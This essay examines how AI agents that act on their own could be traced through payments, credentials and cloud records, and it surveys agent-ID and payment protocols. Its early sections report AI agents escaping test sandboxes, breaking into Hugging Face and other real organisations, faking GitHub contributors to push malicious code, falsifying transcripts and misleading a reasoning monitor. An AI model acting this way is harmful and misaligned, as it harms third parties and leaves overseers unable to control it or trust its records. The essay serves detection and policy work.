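The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had been testing how well two of its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and went to Hugging Face for material related to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a statement that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind. The choice of files was a clue to the intruder's identity, though a human researcher might have wanted the same ones.

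OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. But the investigation led OpenAI's staff to an account at another company where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. By 20 July, nine days after the first commands, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

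These matches were much stronger than most name matches. An access key is usually a long random string, so two investigators are very unlikely to hold the same one by chance. But the keys belonged to the victims, Hugging Face and its users, and led to OpenAI only because OpenAI had found them among its agents' files. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, and Hugging Face might eventually have traced it there without help.

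OpenAI could have acted sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert led staff to a server that agents had taken over. Staff shut the server down, tightened some controls and restarted the tests two days later. Marwan al Shehhi's bank had also noticed a problem and treated it as routine, but it knew very little about its customer. OpenAI knew whose agents these were and could read a record of what they had done.

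### Invented people on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times on several models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several contributors and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

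AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its security software flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The agent had begun up to three days earlier. Staff started reading its records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

This find was also seedless, and it depended on where the software was running. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so going online was not suspicious in itself. Tor use stood out because hardly anyone has a reason to use Tor on a government test machine. Elsewhere, plenty of people use it for good reasons, and an internet provider that flagged them all would mostly flag people who value their privacy.

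The maintainer had much less information than AISI. He could see the proposed code and some accounts that supported it, and he judged the code. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. They did not need to know that the contributor was an AI agent to stop the attack, just as a lender can reject forged payslips without learning what the borrower wanted the money for. AISI does not make clear whether the maintainer refused the code before or after the alert. Either way, GitHub would have had accounts for several people who did not exist, and no indication that they were linked to a research institute in Britain.

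### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be offline, but an error had left them connected.

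The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. When Anthropic contacted the victims, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's records, those two break-ins might never have been discovered.

Outsiders did notice part of one incident. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, after 15 machines had installed it, but Anthropic connected it to an AI agent through its own review.

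The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of records, as it explained in a later assessment. Anthropic found the incident in August, about seven months after it happened. It then ran a far wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Software first picked out the 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

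Judged only by how rare its targets were, this search should have been hopeless. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, some 1,200 times rarer than the terrorists in the earlier example of a country with 50 million account holders. If each incident had one transcript, only about one in 2.3 million transcripts belonged to an incident even after the first stage.

The search was feasible because the second stage could settle most of the doubtful cases. A bank analyst learns little from rereading a flagged payment, but Anthropic's reviewer could read the agent's commands and the replies it received. Millions of false alarms were also tolerable because reading a harmless transcript didn't harm an innocent customer.

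The number of incidents the search missed is harder to estimate. Finding four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is a weak test, because the company could design the search with them in mind. A transcript is also partly the agent's own account of its actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new monitoring tool that reads a model's reasoning, the tool treated this claim as true and would have missed the incident.

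Agents can also falsify the record. Working at OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack. They found that agents had falsified some part of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). All the changes they saw were small, but an investigator who relies on such records needs a second copy that the agent could not reach.

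### Why no bank raised the alarm

In each of these incidents, the first warning came from security software or from a developer searching its own records. A bank would have seen almost nothing, because the organisations running the tests had already paid for the computers, and the agents found everything else they needed for free or obtained it with other people's credentials.

Mythos 5 came closest to needing money. It needed a PyPI account to upload its package, the account required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number. When it could not find a free number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, according to Anthropic. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email service instead.

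If it had succeeded, the financial trace might have been a single small payment for a phone number. The payment processor might have noticed a customer's credentials being used from an unfamiliar computer, or the customer might have complained. The processor would then have blocked the credentials and recorded an ordinary fraud. That record would have been accurate but incomplete, because nothing in the payment would have shown that the fraudster was an AI agent undergoing a test.

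This makes tracking money a less promising way to find an AI actor than to find a terrorist cell. A cell has to pay for food and rent even if it does nothing unusual, whereas an agent's main running cost is computing, which may appear only as part of somebody else's bill.

### What could stand in for an identity

An AI actor has no passport or date of birth, but somebody trained the model, somebody started the agent, and somebody owns the computer it runs on. These can be three different organisations. In the GitHub case, Anthropic had developed the model and AISI was operating it. If GitHub had somehow identified the model as Mythos 5, that would have led it to Anthropic, which would then have had to find out which customer was responsible.

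A developer can do this if the model runs on its own servers, because each request then normally arrives with an access key that belongs to a customer's account. The developer can search for that key, or for a distinctive piece of text the agent posted, much as a bank searches for a name. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and then the developer has no requests to search. Hugging Face could not tell whether the model behind its intruder ran on a developer's servers or on the operator's own machines.

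The host machine is often a better starting point, because a cloud company knows who rents it and how they pay. But an attack may come from a machine that belongs to another victim. During the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents worked partly from a container, a sort of walled-off computer, that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. An investigator who traced the connection would have found an innocent customer whose system the agent had broken into, and would have needed the container's records to get any further.

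Identifying the operator also gives authorities someone to hold responsible. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. OpenAI says it did not intend the attack, which would matter in a criminal case. Even so, investigators can question the company, and its staff can switch the agents off.

### Associates and a file

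The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had associates, contrary to the idea that AI actors have none. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An investigator who had found one of these agents and could read the board would have found the others. The agents in AISI's test were also connected. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents reused them. One GitHub account could therefore lead an investigator to several runs of the test.

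Link analysis would work on agents like these, but the most valuable link was the one from any of them to OpenAI, because all 1,200 were copies of a few models that the company was running. Finding the other 1,199 would show how much damage they had done but add little to what investigators knew about who was responsible. Salem al Hazmi and Hani Hanjour, by contrast, were separate members of a terrorist cell, and each could have carried on if the FBI had arrested the others.

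Using the same model is very weak evidence that two agents are connected, just as using the same phone company is very weak evidence that two people are. A shared storage account or access key is better evidence, but if the key has been on a public website for months, unrelated people may be using it too.

Human helpers would be the most useful associates for tracing an agent, as they were for tracing the North Korean workers. The published accounts of these incidents describe people whom agents deceived or tried to deceive, but nobody who knowingly helped an agent. An agent that needed someone to sign a lease or collect a parcel would have to find a knowing helper.

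OpenAI's records show agents trying to get around the limits on their internet access on 8 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching parts of the internet it was not allowed to reach. But when staff discovered in early July that agents had taken over the server, the people in charge of responding did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The US government had a similar failure to share information in 2000, when the CIA learned that Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles but did not notify the FBI.

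Such a file belongs to a private company, so police cannot search it as they search bank reports. Hugging Face could not look up its intruder in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI had no reason to look until its own alert on 19 July. Without that alert, it might have taken much longer for anyone to connect the two companies' evidence.

A developer may also have evidence about a model rather than about a particular agent. Anthropic rebuilt a version of the test that had gone wrong and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results are closer to a typology than to a watchlist. They suggest which models a developer should watch most carefully, but Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so nearly all the agents running on even the worst model would be harmless.

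### Three ways an AI actor could hold money

An agent whose operator had stopped supporting it would eventually have to pay for its own computing. If it needed $200 a month to rent a server, it could pay from its operator's account, an account in another person's name, or a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The table shows what an investigator could learn from each.

| Where the money is | What could be matched | Who holds that information | What a bank would see |
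|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | Operator's name, card number and access keys | The bank, the cloud company and perhaps the AI developer | A known customer paying for a server |
| Another person's account | That person's name, address and phone; the devices that log in | The bank or payment company | A customer whose habits have changed, or who never had any |
| Self-held wallet | The wallet's address, and the addresses it has dealt with | Anyone can read the payments; exchanges know their customers' names | Nothing, until somebody changes the coins into ordinary money |

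Investigators can learn the most from the operator's account, but it is also the account the bank has the least reason to examine. Suppose a small company lets an agent buy its supplies, and the agent makes 40 card payments a month, worth $6,000 in total. An extra $200 payment to a cloud provider will not stand out, particularly if the company already rents servers. Name screening will not help either, because the account is in a legitimate business's name.

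Software catches stolen cards by comparing a payment with the card's history. If the agent has made every purchase since the company got the card, the same check might only compare the agent's payment with its own earlier ones.

The operator is in a better position than the bank because it knows what it asked the agent to buy. If someone at the company reads the statement and asks about the $200, the bank will receive a complaint, as it does when a customer's card is stolen. These complaints could in time supply the kind of confirmed cases that terrorism models have always lacked. But only operators who check would complain, and a company may have given its purchasing to an agent to avoid checking.

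An account in another person's name could belong to a willing helper, someone the agent has deceived, or a victim of identity theft. The bank may have a better chance of detecting the agent in these cases, because the account's activity may not fit the account holder's life. For example, the bank should ask why a retired teacher has started paying for servers with money from strangers. But people also take up new hobbies and start small businesses, so looking for such mismatches would flag many of them too.

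If an agent opened many such accounts, a payment company could compare them. Fortune (2026) describes a tool from one such company, Stripe, that scores new accounts on features such as internet address, email domain and device. Stripe has been adapting it to stop people signing up repeatedly to cheat AI companies. The same comparison might pick out 20 accounts that one agent had opened from one server, even if the names all differed. It would not show that an AI agent had opened them, and with only one account there would be nothing to compare.

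Once investigators suspect the account, they can start with the person named on it. A helper can say who asked for the favour, and may have messages to prove it. A victim of identity theft probably knows nothing, so investigators would have to rely on login records and where the money went.

Software can create a self-held cryptocurrency wallet in a moment. The wallet needs no account holder, and no company checks a name or identity document. If the cloud company accepts cryptocurrency, the agent can pay its $200 every month without becoming a bank's customer, so no bank runs checks on it.

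An investigator who learns the wallet's address can still trace its payments, as in the North Korean cases. The cloud company can identify the server the wallet paid for, and that server may hold the wallet's keys, so finding the wallet can lead to the server or the reverse. An exchange can also check the address against lists of wallets tied to sanctions or thefts. A new wallet will not be on those lists, but the wallet that first sent it money might be.

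That first payment is probably the best lead. If the operator bought the coins on an exchange, the exchange should know who the operator is. If the agent stole them, the victim may report the theft and give investigators an address to start from. If the agent earned them, whoever hired it can describe the job.

A fourth possibility is mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent had used their servers for mining while they were training it. They discovered this through a firewall alert rather than a payment. Mining takes a lot of computing power, so the owner of the machines has a good chance of noticing it before any bank or exchange does. Miners also usually work through a pool, which shares out the rewards, and the pool's operator knows which wallet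 receives the payments and which internet addresses the work comes from.

If the cloud company accepts only cards, the agent has to turn its coins into ordinary money first. For that it will usually need an account at an exchange or a card company, and the account will need a person's name. The bank that receives the money will see a transfer from an exchange to one of its customers, which is now a common kind of payment, and will have no reason to think the coins belonged to an AI agent.

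## Giving AI agents identifiers before anything goes wrong

Researchers and payment companies have proposed giving AI agents credentials in advance, so that a bank or website can check an agent's credentials even if it is on no watchlist. Card companies mainly want to help shops tell a customer's shopping agent from a hostile bot. The researchers also want to help investigators find whoever is behind an agent that causes harm.

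### What an agent's ID would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one running copy with its own user and history. Two copies of the same model can behave very differently, so it isn't enough to know which model an agent uses. The ID would consist of a unique identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, and information attached to it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it.

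The company that runs the agent for its user would normally issue the ID and send it with each request to another service. The ID need not show the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and a person to a car's number plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

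These IDs would make link analysis easier. In an example from the 2024 paper, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates other agents, some through different AI companies, to make the calls. The phone company records the ID of each agent that places a call. When victims complain, police can follow the links back to the first agent and then to its user. Chan and colleagues accept that police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. A user who runs his own agents could also leave the IDs out, unless the phone company refuses to connect agents without them.

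An ID is useful to several banks only if it refers to the same agent at all of them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Two banks that each received a payment from "agent 17" could not tell from that local identifier whether the same agent had sent both.

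A bank or website would check an agent's ID by the issuer's digital signature. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it, so a website can detect a forged or altered ID. A copied ID is harder to detect, because its signature is genuine. To prevent someone else from using a copy, the agent also has to sign its own messages with a key that the copier doesn't have.

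### One purchase by an authorised agent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses these signatures to tie a purchase to a person's approval. Suppose Maria, who owns a small company, wants an agent to buy printer toner for up to $150 while she is on a flight.

In AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase like this starts with two documents called mandates. One describes what the agent may buy, and the other how much it may spend and with which card. The agent drafts both but cannot approve them. A separate program shows them to Maria, checks her fingerprint and signs them with her private key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this program to be ordinary software that does not rely on a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

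While Maria is in the air, the agent finds toner for $130, and the shop sends it a signed record of the basket and the price. The agent uses its own key to sign a second pair of mandates for that exact basket. It sends the payment mandates to the company that holds Maria's card details. That company checks both signatures and her $150 limit, then issues a token for this payment. The shop checks that the basket is something Maria allowed. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket, and the agent receives signed receipts.

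If Maria later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what her agent did. Investigators could use the same documents to trace a payment to the agent's key, and then to the key of the person who authorised it.

These checks could also stop an agent from secretly using its owner's card to rent a server for $200 a month. If the owner had signed a mandate only for toner, the server payment would fail. But an owner who got tired of approving small purchases might sign a mandate for anything up to $6,500 a month, and then the server payment would pass every check.

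AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign instead of the user. The shop then checks the signature against a list of trusted providers. An investigator can trace the signature only to the provider, whose records should show which user approved the purchase.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops recognise approved agents. Visa vets each agent and gives the approved ones a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop uses the agent's public key to verify the signature on its request. Finextra's *The role of Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* adds that the shop finds that key in Visa's directory, and that signatures soon expire so that nobody can reuse an old request. An approved signature does not by itself show that Maria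 wanted toner, so a shop may need both kinds of check.

### How far the schemes had got by late 2026

AP2 is still at version 0.2. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry association known for its login standards. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised. Nishant Kaushik, the association's chief technology officer, sees the two as complementary, with AP2 setting out how companies communicate a user's consent and Verifiable Intent supplying the evidence of it. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing the payment standard.

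More than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are testing agent payments with Visa. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that Visa has opened the tests to shops and payment companies and more than 140 participants have joined. Some companies have gone beyond testing, including Worldline, a payments firm that completed live agent purchases in several European countries in the summer of 2026.

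Agent payment volumes remain small. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Its chief executive expected agent payments to remain very small relative to Visa's business over the next four quarters. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value.

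### Cryptocurrency payments without a mandate

An agent can also pay through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how it works. The agent asks a website for data, and the website replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a digital coin pegged to the dollar, and the website sends the data. The agent needs no account with the website, and no person has to approve the payment.

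Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one network, Base, by September 2026. There had been about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. Ordinary software can also use the x402 protocol, so some of these payments may not have come from AI agents.

Most of the payments are tiny. On Base, 87% were for ten cents or less, and FintecDaily's totals for all networks give an average of about 30 cents. CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone* reports that the XRP Ledger, another network, had handled about 10.9 million x402 payments by October, but at the prices it gives, they total only about $20,000. Agents mostly buy answers from AI models, followed by data and search services, but they can also buy computing power, which an AI actor would need most.

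Investigators can trace these payments from a known wallet, as they did with the North Korean workers' salaries, but x402 does not tie the wallet to a person. A website could also require a signed mandate, and AP2's published sample code shows an agent paying through x402 under one. But an AI actor could choose websites that accept x402 payments without a mandate.

### When a missing credential is the signal

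A watchlist flags only known suspects. Under a registration scheme, a website could let registered agents through and question any other AI actor, even one nobody had heard of, just as police can stop a car with no number plates without knowing who is driving it.

But many harmless agents would have no credential either. Suppose a million harmless agents and 100 AI actors are paying for online services. Eighty of the AI actors have no credential, while the other 20 use a stolen one or one that their operator obtained for them. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

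| Harmless agents without a credential | AI actors without a credential | Chance that an agent without a credential is an AI actor |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 80 | 1 in 6,251 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 1 in 1,251 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 126 |

A missing credential becomes stronger evidence that an agent is harmful as more harmless agents register. Even in the last row, more than 99% of the agents without a credential are harmless. They may be hobby projects or old programs, or their owners may object to registering.

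A website can narrow this group by asking owners to register their agents, which a bank looking for terrorists cannot do. Suppose that in the middle row, 95% of the harmless agents are then registered and none of the AI actors can be. That leaves 5,000 harmless agents and 80 AI actors unregistered, so about one in 64 is an AI actor. Investigators could reasonably look into a group like that, although some of the AI actors would probably have moved to a website that didn't ask for registration.

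Chan and colleagues recommend restricting agents without IDs rather than banning them, for example by limiting how often they can make transactions. This seems sensible because many of these agents would be harmless, but a patient AI actor could still operate within the limits. A spending limit of $50 a day would barely affect a hobbyist, but it would also let an AI actor rent a server for $7 a day.

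### Stolen credentials and agents that pass as people

AI agents used other people's access keys in the 2026 incidents, so a registration scheme has to be designed with theft in mind. AP2 limits the damage by tying a mandate to one agent's key and recommending that the mandate expire as soon as the task could be finished. A thief with Maria's mandate and her agent's private key could only buy toner. A stolen key for a Visa-approved agent might be more useful to a thief, because shops would keep trusting it until someone noticed the theft.

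The owner of a stolen ID may also get the blame for what the thief does. Chan and colleagues warn that people falsely accused this way may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and they say investigators should not rely on an ID alone.

Even a genuine credential is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A company that charges developers to approve their agents could have a similar incentive to approve too many.

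A bigger problem is that an agent can pretend to be a person. The table assumes that the website knows which customers are agents. Suppose it also has 5 million human customers, who have no agent credentials, and it can't tell them from the 80 AI actors. In the middle row, the chance that a customer without a credential is an AI actor then falls from one in 1,251 to about one in 64,000. That isn't much better than the base rate of one in 100,000 for terrorists in the earlier example.

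Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles in which visitors pick out traffic lights, for example, to separate people from software, but these tests have become unreliable. Requiring customers to prove that they are human would be more robust. Some technical schemes let people do this without revealing their names, but they would still burden millions of people to find 80 agents. An AI actor might also get around them by paying a helper to take the test.

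Some websites don't check IDs at all. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned users about websites that lacked it. Let's Encrypt, a free service, made the necessary certificates easy to get, and Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. But if that service issued IDs automatically to anyone who asked, an AI actor could get one too. The ID would help a website recognise the agent when it came back, but not trace it to a person.

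### Checking who rents the computers

Cloud-computing companies could check their customers even if websites do not check agents. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require these companies to verify customers much as banks do. A company renting a large amount of computing power would have to give its registration details, its directors' names and the identities of the people who own it. The cloud company would check these against government lists and report high-risk customers.

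Egan and Heim mainly want to know who is developing the most powerful AI models, and especially whether the Chinese military is using American chips to do it. But in a footnote they imagine an AI system that spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power. They want cloud companies to verify that their customers are legitimate legal entities, so that a rogue AI could not rent computers.

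The proposed threshold would make this difficult. The checks would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, whose cost Egan and Heim put at about $50 million. An AI actor spending $200 a month would take more than 20,000 years to spend that much. The scheme might catch an AI actor that tried to train a powerful successor, unless it split the work among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies share information to detect this, but competition law may restrict what they can tell one another.

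In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising it. The rule would have done little about an AI actor that rented a server in an American's name. Sanctions law already bars American cloud companies from serving people on OFAC's list, but a new AI actor would not be on it.

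Checking the identity of every customer, even the smallest, would make it harder for an AI agent to rent a server without a person's help. A helper like Minh Vong could still rent one with his own passport, but investigators would then have his real name.

The government would also have to enforce the checks. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

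### Speed, working hours and other signs of automation

Without a credential to check, a company can still look for behaviour that suggests a customer is software. Chan and colleagues mention speed as a possible test. A website could restrict, or watch more closely, any customer who moves through its pages faster than the average person. A threshold set at the average would flag about half of all human customers, so it would have to be much higher. An agent that knew about the test could pass it by slowing down.

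Round-the-clock activity is another possible sign, because a person has to sleep. But companies' billing software can also pay invoices at three in the morning, and a family or an office sharing an account may use it at all hours. Neither speed nor round-the-clock activity shows whether anybody authorised the agent, because Maria's agent is as fast as an AI actor and can also run day and night.

These signs also get weaker as ordinary agents become more common. If an AI actor had made 1,000 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025, when others had made about 1,500, it would have accounted for 40% of the total. Among 138 million payments, those 1,000 would be about one in 138,000.

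Wallets show a similar change. wallstreet-online reports that the median time from a wallet's first funding to its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, apparently because people were setting up wallets specifically for agents. An investigator might once have found it odd for someone to spend from a new wallet within an hour of funding it, but this is now typical.

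More agents also give a payment company more data on how honest agents behave, which could help it notice one that behaves differently. But the company would still need confirmed cases of AI actors to learn which differences matter, and so far there are very few.

Refused payments may be a better sign than speed. If Maria's agent has a mandate to buy toner and tries 30 times to rent a server, the company that holds her card details will refuse every attempt. The company could notice the pattern without any prior information about the agent, and it would know to call Maria. The agent may only be faulty, but she would want to know about that too. This works only for agents with a mandate, and an agent that understood its limits might never attempt a payment outside them.

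### Telling banks what an agent used

Existing financial rules are written for people and companies. The Financial Action Task Force's standards require banks to identify their customers, including those who use AI agents. An agent is not a legal entity, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the bank's customer is the person or company that holds the account. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks about criminals who use AI-generated pictures and videos to get past identity checks. The warning was about people using AI as a tool, but an AI actor could try the same trick to open an account.

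The law is less clear about responsibility. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no country has established rules on who is liable for what an autonomous agent does, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. The United States has no federal law on AI identity. A bank that found an AI actor using a customer's account might therefore be unable to tell who was responsible for a payment it made, even if the bank knew who the customer was.

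AI developers could help banks by telling them what an agent used during an incident. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting among the systems agents will need, and the 2024 paper proposes linking an agent's ID to earlier incidents. A developer could go further and send banks and exchanges the wallet addresses, phone numbers and email accounts it found in the agent's records. A bank could use these as seeds for a search even if the agent had never had a name.

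AI developers may have difficulty finding a lawful way to send agents' identifiers. A developer would probably not qualify for the legal protection that Section 314(b) gives banks. It could go to the FBI, which could then ask for a search under Section 314(a), but only with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. Evidence that an agent stole money and moved it between wallets might meet that test, but evidence that it spent its operator's money on a server might not.

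The developer would also have to separate what belonged to the agent from what belonged to its victims. If an agent used a stolen card, the card number would be in its records, and a bank that treated the number as suspicious could close the victim's account. The taskforces that share suspects' names with banks similarly risk harming innocent customers. Some items would also go out of date quickly. A free phone number, for example, may soon have another user.

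A wallet address can go out of date too, because the agent may move to a new wallet. An exchange could still look for other wallets funded by whoever first paid into the old one.
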